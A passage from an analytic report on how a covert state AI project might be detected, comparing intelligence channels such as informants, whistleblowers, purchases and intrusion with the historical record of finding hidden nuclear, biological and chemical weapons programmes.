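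| Tuskegee, where doctors left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

With the lowest estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, a project of 200 people has a 0.4% chance of exposure over five years. With the highest estimate, the chance is 21%, or 7% if we count only the 60 people who know the project's purpose. Grimes calculates that at most 2,521 people can be involved in a secret if the risk of exposure over five years is to stay below 5%. That calculation uses the lowest estimate, and the highest reduces the limit to 42 people.

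The invented model assumed a 15% chance each year that informants would expose the project. Grimes's highest value of p gives about 5%. His model leaves out foreign services that recruit project staff, so the true figure should be higher than his, but his data don't show how much higher.

Grimes's original formula also mishandled changes in the number of people. It multiplied the time elapsed by the current risk, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died. In PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models for changing risks in 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead, and including the 300 builders in the first year then raises the 21% to 26%. The corrected model still gives even a conspiracy of millions a 37% chance of surviving its first year, because φ cannot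 exceed 1, but this limit makes almost no difference for 200 people.

The estimates of p are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. That makes p too high. But Grimes also counts whole institutions, a deliberate choice to favour the conspirators, which pushes p too low. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be about 0.04%, and the invented project would have a 32% chance of exposure over five years.

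Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets worked at the institutions and found out about them, but were not conspirators themselves. If so, the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, which Hagen thinks nobody can measure. For a covert AI project, these people would include a technician who sees a screen they weren't meant to see and a former colleague who wonders where half the team has gone.

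Hagen also points out that a secret often needs to last only until the people keeping it have what they want, and that a leak exposes nothing if nobody believes it. The three cases are all American, and p is probably lower in a country where talking to a foreigner can mean prison or death.

### Agents and defectors

A recruited agent can keep reporting from inside the project, so an intelligence service learns how the work is progressing as well as what it is for. A defector can answer questions for months, but their information starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. The usual examples of defectors are Vladimir Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel, who revealed secrets of the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes respectively.

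*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, discusses how to recruit such people. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents), thinks many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. Some may respond to an appeal to help the West beat China. Others consider that rivalry trivial beside the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and would want to hear that the United States will develop it more carefully. If a covert project had cut corners on safety, that concern might lead its staff to talk.

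Mulligan's more practical worry is that a case officer may hear something important and not recognise it. Headquarters can send officers a list of things to ask about, but an officer who knows nothing about AI won't report a chance remark about chips or model performance. He recommends basic AI training for all case officers, wherever they serve, and regularly updated lists of the information analysts need.

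### Whistleblowers and interviews

An agreement could make it legal, and even profitable, to report a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes rewards, anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries. Under its proposal, contractors and local residents could report violations, as well as employees. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had reported it later received $83 million in awards.

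This arrangement would be hard to copy if the violator is a government, because there may be no fine to pay the reward from. The parties would have to set money aside in advance and offer the informant's family a safe way out of the country. Baker and colleagues would keep whistleblowing non-public and limit it to a narrow set of violations, which might make it easier for governments to accept.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* concedes that a determined government can still stop its employees from contacting inspectors. It suggests regular in-person interviews, with some fixed questions and room to follow up. If inspectors interview everyone, or a random sample, nobody attracts suspicion just by talking to them. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to work mainly by revealing inconsistencies between accounts. They note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate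 as a violation in itself.

Interviews at declared laboratories could help to find an undeclared one, since a hidden project may recruit its researchers from them. Suppose 30 researchers disappear from laboratories that employ 3,000, and 300 of those who remain know that something is odd about the disappearances. If inspectors interview 50 people at random, they will almost certainly meet at least one of the 300. But if only one in twenty of the 300 would say anything, the inspectors' chance of hearing about it falls to 22%.

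Some proposals would give employees of secret projects a way to object internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected channels for dissent in a government-led effort to build AI of roughly human ability or beyond. It would also require reports at regular intervals, whenever the project passed certain levels of compute, and whenever a worrying capability appeared. Internal channels could make the project safer but also harder to detect from abroad, because employees whose concerns are addressed may have less reason to go public. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed flaws in the FBI's forensic work, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, and he might not have gone further if they had acted on them.

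Reliable lie detection would transform interviews, but it does not exist. According to *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood 2021), the JASON panel of scientists told the US Defense Department in 2008 that the polygraph did well above chance on questions about a specific incident but was not useful for screening. The panel found no mature technology for detecting deception at a distance and called voice stress analysis useless. Mulligan cites a 2025 AI model that used people's faces, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, though he expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. Even at 98% accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 interviewees were hiding a project, the system would flag about 10 liars and 20 honest people. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse a tool that worked.

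### Publications, job advertisements and payments

A secret project can be revealed when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. The method is weaker for AI because companies already keep much of their research to themselves, and because researchers also stop publishing for ordinary reasons. If 20,000 people regularly published on AI and 5% stopped each year, a covert project's 30 researchers would be hard to pick out among the 1,000 who stopped. A stronger sign would be if six specialists in training AI models across distant sites left the same institute in one spring and their old employer would not say where they went.

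Job advertisements show which skills an employer lacks, and roughly when. An advertisement for engineers to keep a 20,000-chip cluster running reveals more about what a building is for than the building's cooling towers do. But the owner of a covert project would probably approach candidates privately, so any advertisements would most likely come from contractors, who need electricians and cooling technicians and may not know why the customer wants secrecy.

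Orders for transformers and chillers suggest when a site will open, and orders for fast network switches suggest that the chips will work together on training. The invented project's chips would cost around $350 million at the price implied by the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100e. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with suspected money laundering, and that officials compare these reports with customs data. One American bank's report in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. However, buyers can hide behind shell companies, and customs data don't cover chips that never cross a border. A foreign government also cannot require a Chinese state bank to report a payment in yuan.

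Analysts outside government could apply the same approach to public records, using shared names, addresses and directors to link company registers, import records, building permits, grid applications, water permits and job advertisements. For instance, a new company might lease an old factory, apply for a 30-megawatt connection, and have the same director as a firm that imports network switches. Each record is unremarkable on its own, but few companies would have all three.

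Most of the companies this method identified would be building ordinary data centers, so analysts would then have to remove every site they already knew about. The method would work best in countries that publish a lot.

### Intercepted messages and intrusion

Even when encryption hides the content of messages, an intelligence service may be able to see who contacts whom, when and how often. If a ministry, a chip importer and a remote industrial site communicate regularly, analysts can connect facts about them that mean little separately. Messages the service can read reveal far more, because managers discuss deadlines, failures and what they expect the model to do.

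Breaking into the project's computers would provide the best evidence. Training logs record the model's size, the number of operations completed and how quickly performance is improving. Test results show what the model can already do. An analyst could use these to estimate how many months remain, more directly than with any other source in this section.

A hidden project would presumably keep its main cluster off the internet, but its purchasing, payroll and staff phones are harder to isolate. Hacking also creates political problems, because an intruder who can read the training logs may also be able to steal or sabotage the model, and the owner cannot know that the intruder only wanted to look. Baker and colleagues describe national intelligence as more adversarial than their other layers of verification and harder for third parties to check.

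### What AI may do to intelligence work

Mulligan expects AI to make technical collection cheap and widely available, as has already happened with satellite images. He concludes that human sources will become more valuable because they supply information that not every rival can collect, such as leaders' intentions or files on computers with no outside connection.

This argument concerns the value of one more agent, not how easily services can find one. Mulligan expects recruiting and meeting agents to become more dangerous as cameras, drones and facial recognition let security services follow suspected intelligence officers around the clock and search old recordings for patterns. In a detection model, the yearly chance of detection through informants could therefore fall even as each informant became more useful.

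He also expects more false information. A fabricator can use a language model to create a plausible career, consistent reports and supporting photographs, which once took unusual talent or the help of an intelligence service. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability of a covert project from 5% to 24%. If fabrication tripled the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the same alarm would raise it to only about 10%.

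Interception has a similar problem. Mulligan imagines a state that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest. A human source might know which calls were real without knowing what anyone said. He suggests using AI to check sources as well, for example by watching whether agents work where they claim.

AI may also find flaws in the way software implements encryption, and it makes deceptive emails more convincing. Mulligan sees this as a reason to return to leaving messages in hidden places. An intelligence service looking for a covert project could also use these weaknesses, since the project's staff depend on electronic communication.

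Mulligan's article is mostly about what intelligence officers should do and makes few claims about current operations. It offers the informed opinion of someone who did that job, but no data on how often human sources succeed.

### When AI does the research

Detection through human sources depends on people doing the work. AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories, but people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Experts disagree about how much further automation will go. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

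Suppose automation cut the invented project's 80 researchers and engineers to 20. The total staff would fall only from 200 to 140, because the site would still need guards and people to replace broken parts, but the number who knew the purpose might fall from 60 to 20. With Grimes's highest p, the chance that one of them exposes the project within five years would drop from 7% to 2.4%. If faster research also halved the project's length, the chance would drop to 1.2%. Automation would thus remove many of the people whose knowledge is most useful to outsiders, and most of the remaining staff would know only that the building is full of chips.

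Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets, but he thinks what remains could still be decisive. The 20 people would also be easier to vet, pay well and watch.

A project that replaces research staff with AI systems needs more chips and power to run them, or has less of both for training. The systems' plans, code and results would also all be on the project's computers, where a single successful intrusion could reveal more than any one human researcher knows.

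## How hidden nuclear, biological and chemical programmes were found or missed

The invented project's 38% annual chance of discovery came from five guesses. Hidden weapons programmes provide a check on that figure, because historians now know roughly when many of them began and when outsiders found out. The detection lag in the table runs from the start of a programme until outsiders knew with some confidence what it was for. Most start dates could be wrong by a year or so, since governments rarely begin such work with a single decision.

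| Programme | Start | First outside identification | Public disclosure | Detection lag | Deciding channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American bomb | 1940 | Autumn 1941, by the Soviet Union | August 1945 | 1–2 years | Spies in Britain |
| Soviet bomb | 1943 | By 1946; first test in September 1949 | September 1949 | About 3 years (6 to the test) | For the test, fallout in air samples |
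| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | December 1960 | December 1960 | Nearly 3 years | Aerial photographs, then reports from the ground |
| South African bomb | 1974 | August 1977 | August 1977 (test site); March 1993 (bombs) | About 3 years | Soviet satellite images |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1974 | October 1989 | 1992 | About 15 years | Defector |
| Argentine enrichment plant | 1978 | 1981 or 1983 (disputed) | November 1983 | 3–5 years | Argentina's own announcement |
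| Iraqi electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | June 1991 | July 1991 | About 9 years | Defector, then inspectors after a war |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1985 | Suspected by 1990; proven in mid-1995 | August 1995 | About 10 years | Import records, then a defector |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1995 | 2000 | December 2003 | About 5 years | Agents in the supply network |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | About 2 years | Intelligence whose origin is still disputed |
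| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | About 6 years | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Several sources together |

The lags depend on what counts as the start. Iran began building the Natanz plant around 2000, but its research on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, went back to 1985. Counting from 1985 gives a lag of 17 years instead of two. Disclosure can also come long after identification. British intelligence concluded in 2000 that a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was probably supplying Libya, but it kept this secret while it and the CIA learned more about the network.

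Satellite images came close to settling a case by themselves only in South Africa, where a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. In most of the other cases, the deciding evidence came from people, or from documents and photographs that somebody had taken out. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) similarly concludes that the surest way to find hidden warheads is for somebody who knows about them to talk, because a house-sized building could hold hundreds of them and shielding blocks their radiation.

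### Silent journals and a late estimate

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped. He was unusually well placed to notice because two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and no American physicist had responded in print. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, who later recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Flerov was a Red Army lieutenant when he came across the foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin and to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project.

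Flerov's inference worked because fission was a tiny field and he knew its leading names. If each of ten such authors had a 30% chance of falling silent for ordinary reasons, the chance of all ten doing so would be about six in a million. But that calculation assumes independence, and the war gave physicists a shared innocent reason to stop publishing, since many had moved to radar. Although Flerov was right, this made his evidence weaker than it looks in hindsight.

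Soviet intelligence knew before he did. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* dates its first reports on the British and American effort to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. The silence of the journals was therefore a second source, but it had some value because Soviet security chiefs suspected that the British had planted the spies' reports, and silence across a whole literature is harder to fake than a document.

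American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb but misjudged how fast. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that the agencies thought 1953 the most probable date, while Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on 3 September, yet a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

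Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* attributes the failure of American intelligence on the Soviet bomb project to poor organisation. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the earlier intelligence effort against the German bomb project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and no one had that authority over the later effort against the Soviet Union. Espionage also helped to make American estimates of Soviet progress wrong, since Soviet scientists had a stolen American design to copy. Analysts who discover a covert AI project could likewise underestimate its progress if they don't know that it began with a stolen model.

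### Iraq's obsolete machines

Iraq's main enrichment effort escaped notice for nine years even though it used large buildings, heavy equipment and a lot of electricity. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Their preferred method used calutrons, machines that send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the light and heavy atoms land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them as inefficient.

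*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes Iraq's secret nuclear programme as largely missed by international inspections. Inspectors regularly visited declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, while secret work went on in nearby buildings. Western analysts were mostly looking for centrifuges, and export-control officers watched for centrifuge parts. Much of the information Iraq needed to build calutrons was public, and its factories could make many of the components. The plant at Tarmiya had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a larger military zone, and buried cables carried its power from a distant substation.

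American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than 20. In the months after the war, a defector described Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium. Satellites also photographed Iraqi crews moving large metal discs, which a veteran of the Manhattan Project recognised as calutron parts. On 28 June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a base near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme nine days later.

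American satellites had covered Iraq for years, but analysts failed to recognise the method because they had ruled it out. Recognition is the factor d in the earlier auditing formula, and more photographs would not have improved it. A covert AI project could likewise escape notice by using hardware or training methods that rivals consider too inefficient to watch for.

### Missing growth medium and a defector

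Iraq's biological weapons programme began in 1985 and survived four years of very intrusive inspections after the Gulf War. Western governments had suspected it by 1990 and vaccinated some of their soldiers against anthrax. Iraq claimed to have done only a little defensive research, and inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) at first found no proof to the contrary.

Inspectors made progress by examining Iraq's imports. Records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, while its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. The inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons.

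Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan five weeks later. Much of the defection's value came from what the Iraqi government disclosed because it could not know what he would reveal. It soon admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. The disclosures also exposed a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from inspected reactor fuel.

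This is the closest precedent for chip accounting, but it was a much easier case. More than 40% of the imported medium was missing, and almost none of it had an innocent use. The hypothetical project's 20,000 chips are 0.1% of the world's stock and would be useful to any company.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of three depositary states for the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons from 1975. At about the same time, it created Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other medical products while secretly developing weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. Biopreparat eventually ran dozens of institutes and factories and employed some 30,000 people. The convention had no inspections, and fermenters used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

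Outsiders had a warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The dispute lasted until the early 1990s, when scientists visited the city and mapped the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

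Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account showed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was many times larger than Western services had believed and that most of it was inside a civilian organisation. The British and American governments raised the programme with Soviet leaders privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

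Biopreparat had about as many staff as Grimes counted for the PRISM surveillance programme, but it stayed hidden for around 15 years, compared with six for PRISM. This fits the earlier suspicion that each person is less likely to expose a secret in a given year in a police state, although many of the 30,000 staff probably knew only their own part. Biopreparat also shows that a large workforce doesn't guarantee early detection when most of the buildings have a believable civilian purpose, as nearly all data centers do.

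### Buildings that images could not explain

American U-2 aircraft photographed the construction site at Dimona, Israel, in 1958, but the United States did not confidently identify it as a reactor until December 1960. Syria did more to hide its reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Builders added extra walls and a false roof to hide its resemblance to the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, and they ran the cooling pipes underground to the river. American analysts had noticed the building by 2006 but could not tell what it was for.

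In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside and around the building during construction. They showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and tubes in its top arranged like those at Yongbyon. The photographs also helped analysts make sense of the pump house and pipe trench in satellite images. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007.

When American officials published their evidence in April 2008, they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

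The reactor would have produced about 25 megawatts of heat, close to the 28 megawatts of the hypothetical AI project. Heat did not help anyone discover the reactor, because it had never run. Heat could not reveal a data center either until its owner switched on the chips.

### Two tunnels

In 1998, American satellite images showed North Korean crews digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. Some intelligence analysts thought it would hold a reactor or a plutonium plant, in violation of a 1994 agreement. The suspicion reached the press in August and nearly wrecked the agreement. After months of negotiation, North Korea let an American team inspect the site in May 1999, around the time the United States was sending it a large amount of food aid. The team found miles of unfinished, empty tunnels. Their layout was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor or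 for a plant to process its fuel, and a second visit a year later found no change.

Fordow, on a military base near Qom, also looked like tunnel entrances and heaps of rock from above. American, British and French intelligence followed the work for several years, and by early 2009 they had enough evidence from other sources to conclude that the halls would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. That is far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

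The three governments waited even longer, partly because accusing Iran too early would have let it claim that the tunnels were for something else. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a new enrichment plant, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The three leaders made their case public four days later.

The images supported the same inference at both sites. It was right at Fordow, where sources who knew what was inside supported it, and wrong at Kumchang-ri, where analysts relied mostly on the digging and North Korea's reputation. A visit can settle such a question only if the host doesn't control what the visitors see. A former Argentine official recalled that a nuclear attaché at the American embassy asked to inspect the site of Argentina's secret enrichment plant after seeing satellite images.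 The official said the Argentines camouflaged everything and let the attaché talk to nobody. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) suggests that this visit may be why a 1985 CIA paper claimed the plant had been known since 1981, although earlier assessments never mentioned it.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The most damaging false alarm concerned Iraq, which had deceived other countries about its weapons programmes a decade earlier. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of US intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

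One main piece of evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was an order for some 60,000 aluminum tubes. Most American intelligence agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew the most about centrifuges, correctly judged that they were for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq made biological agents in trucks came mainly from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him, and American analysts treated a few weak supporting sources as confirmation, though they had little evidence beyond his reports.

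Iraq's earlier deceptions made it hard for any later evidence to count in its favour. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections at some 400 sites, including places that American intelligence had suggested, without finding active programmes. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Officials who assumed that Iraq could hide anything took the lack of findings as evidence that it had hidden its programmes successfully. Hussein Kamel had also told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his statement stayed confidential until weeks before the invasion.

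Bollfrass thinks Iraq's deliberate ambiguity, meant to deter Iran, probably contributed to the error in the American assessments. The record since 1991 justified some suspicion in 2002, but not near-certainty. The near-certainty persisted because few people asked whether the same evidence could also fit an Iraq with no weapons programmes.

A chemical case from 1998 has the same weakness on a smaller scale. American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and most of the technical evidence against it came from one soil sample. A CIA source had collected the soil, which reportedly contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. No public evidence has since shown that the factory made weapons.

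### How often intelligence services were right

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so several scholars have scored larger sets of estimates. They disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Alexander Montgomery examined American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of the study that Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It finds that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributes them mainly to policy. Montgomery's example is North Korea, where warnings about uranium enrichment grew more ominous as American policy hardened. The example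 is weaker now, because North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in November 2010.

Bollfrass reaches nearly the opposite result in an article for Good Authority. He finds that American and British estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. West and East German estimates were wrong half the time.

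Scholars probably disagree partly because they count different things. If analysts write 20 estimates of a country and exaggerate in two, a scholar who counts each estimate will find them right 90% of the time, but one who gives each country a single grade may record an overestimate. Scholars also ask different questions, and it is easier to judge whether a country is seeking a bomb than how far its programme has progressed. Most countries are not seeking one, so a high score on whether they are partly reflects easy cases.

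Miller (2021) studied close to 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, most with a ten-year horizon. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* has enough detail to calculate their sensitivity and false alarm rate.

| | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
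| Real cases that analysts recognised | 78% (14 of 18) | 77% (43 of 56) |
| False alarms among innocent cases | 72% (18 of 25) | 8% (8 of 100) |

All of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 1950s, analysts suspected almost everyone, including Belgium, Canada and Sweden. When they expressed certainty, they were right 43% of the time in the 1950s and 94% of the time in the 1960s.

Miller concludes that forecasts improved because analysts learned from their early mistakes. Better satellites do not seem to explain the change, because the first American photographic satellites concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, whereas the forecasts that improved most concerned allies and neutral countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden. The official review of January 1961 on the late detection of Dimona recommended more collection and more sharing between agencies,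 but it does not seem to explain the change either, because accuracy had already risen by 1960.

The rates for the 1960s are slightly better than the 60% sensitivity and 10% false alarm rate in the earlier worked example. But they measure how well analysts judged governments' intentions, often those of friendly democracies, which is a different task from finding a disguised building in a hostile state. Repeated assessments of one country are also not independent.

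Bollfrass's comparison of American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina shows that more information about intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate. In 1969, British intelligence promised six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, but conceded that India could prepare a single demonstration secretly. India exploded a device underground in May 1974 without warning. Analysts in all three countries had wrongly assumed that India would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors for explosives.

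According to his Good Authority article, estimates of programmes were better where civilian sites were inspected more strictly, and worse for large programmes and those that relied heavily on imports. The result for imports is surprising, since a foreign supply chain should leave records, and it is a reason for caution about how much chip sales data will reveal. The result for size is compatible with big projects being easier to notice, because analysts can know that a programme exists and still misjudge what it is doing.

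### Programmes missing from the record

The table of lags includes only programmes that eventually came to light, as Grimes's three secrets did, so the table makes detection look faster and more reliable than it was.

The same problem affects the best data on secret plants. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and similar plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that may have been built in secret. The original version included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed its existence. Researchers can therefore use the data to count the known plants that began in secret, but not to estimate what fraction of all secret plants became known.

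A few cases suggest what may have gone undetected. South Korean scientists enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000, and outsiders learned the details when the government reported it in 2004. Syria declared fewer than 30 chemical weapons sites after 2013. In 2025, after the Assad government fell, international inspectors estimated that there might be more than 100 others. War, defeat or an announcement by the owner also exposed several programmes in the table. Without the Gulf War, Iraq's calutrons might have stayed hidden for years longer.

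Probably no complete nuclear arsenal has gone undetected. Making fissile material takes large plants, governments usually want rivals to know about a finished deterrent, and secrets come out when regimes fall and archives open. Laboratory work, abandoned projects and biological programmes are much more likely to have escaped detection, because they are small or look like civilian science. A covert AI project is harder to hide than a biological laboratory because it needs more power and equipment, but easier to hide than a nuclear arsenal because its building looks like thousands of others.

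People who run hidden programmes also learn from earlier ones that were found. Iran's Natanz site was a large complex on open ground, while its later site at Fordow was smaller and under a mountain. Iran was operating about 18,000 centrifuges at three sites in Natanz and Fordow when Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Iran Watch expects any future Iranian attempt to build a bomb quickly to use undeclared sites with a smaller footprint. Future programmes may therefore take longer to detect than past ones did, although searchers have better sensors than they had in 1960.

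### Base rates

Outsiders identified two of the 12 programmes in the table within about two years, eight within five years and 11 within ten, if the borderline Libyan and Argentine cases are counted as taking five years. The next table compares these rates with the invented model and shows how they would change if there were other programmes that nobody found.

| Share identified within | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
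|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 known programmes | 17% | 67% | 92% |
| With 3 more that nobody found | 13% | 53% | 73% |
| With 12 more that nobody found | 8% | 33% | 46% |
| Invented model, independent channels | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| Invented model, half well hidden | 50% | 68% | 80% |

The sample is so small that the true five-year detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%, even if no programmes were missing from it. Famous cases are also not a random selection. A reasonable reading is that outsiders find a third to two-thirds of serious hidden programmes within five years. The 91% estimate from independent channels is above that range, and the 68% estimate from the mixed version is at its upper edge.

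The gap is widest over two years, where the weapons record gives an 8–17% chance of discovery and the model gives at least 50%. Weapons programmes often begin with a few scientists and some imported equipment, and construction comes later. An AI project that collected 20,000 chips and fitted out a building in its first year would be more exposed at the start, so its early odds of discovery should be higher than the weapons record implies, though it is hard to say by how much.

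False alarm rates vary even more. In Miller's data, the rate was 72% for the late 1950s and 8% for the 1960s. Montgomery found overestimates for nine of 16 countries. These figures all concern judgements about countries. To judge an alarm about a single site, an analyst would need to know how many suspicious tunnels and buildings intelligence services examined and dismissed, and nobody has published that count.

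The detection record looks better when compared with how much work the programmes still had to do. Ten of the 12 had not yet produced a usable weapon when outsiders identified them. The exceptions were the two biological programmes, which did not have to spend years making uranium or plutonium. Early identification did not stop the United States, the Soviet Union, Israel or South Africa from building bombs, but it gave others time to respond, and some of the later programmes ended in air strikes or a negotiated surrender. A detection lag of three to five years still left time to respond because a bomb usually took longer to build. The hypothetical AI project needs five years if it starts from scratch, but only two if it starts with a stolen model.

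## What carries over from weapons verification to AI, and how suspicion becomes a decision

Outsiders took a median of about three years to identify the ten nuclear programmes in the table of detection lags, but about 10 and 15 years to identify the two biological ones. How soon they should expect to find a covert AI project therefore depends partly on whether it is more like a nuclear programme or a biological one.

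### Nuclear and biological features of AI

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI | Closer analogy | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Few; strains and growth medium are cheap | Advanced chips from a few factories | Nuclear | Easier |
| Visible plant | Reactors, enrichment halls | A few rooms in a vaccine factory | A building drawing tens of megawatts | Nuclear, except for very small sites | Easier |
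| Civilian uses of the equipment | Reactor fuel | Beer, vaccines, medicines | Most of the computing industry | Biological | Harder |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs new material | A vial can seed a new culture | A finished model is a file | Biological | Late detection is worth little |
| Telltale test | A nuclear explosion | Usually none | None | Biological | Harder |
| Pace | Years | Months to years | Months to years, and getting shorter | Neither | Less time to search |
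| Capable actors | Nine armed states | Dozens of states, perhaps small groups | A few companies, with others close behind | Nuclear for now | Easier for now |

AI resembles nuclear weapons in the features that help searchers find a site, but it resembles biological weapons in most of the features that would reveal the site's purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also places AI between the two. It draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas the same fermenter can serve a brewery or a weapons programme, and the plant around it is full of commercial secrets.

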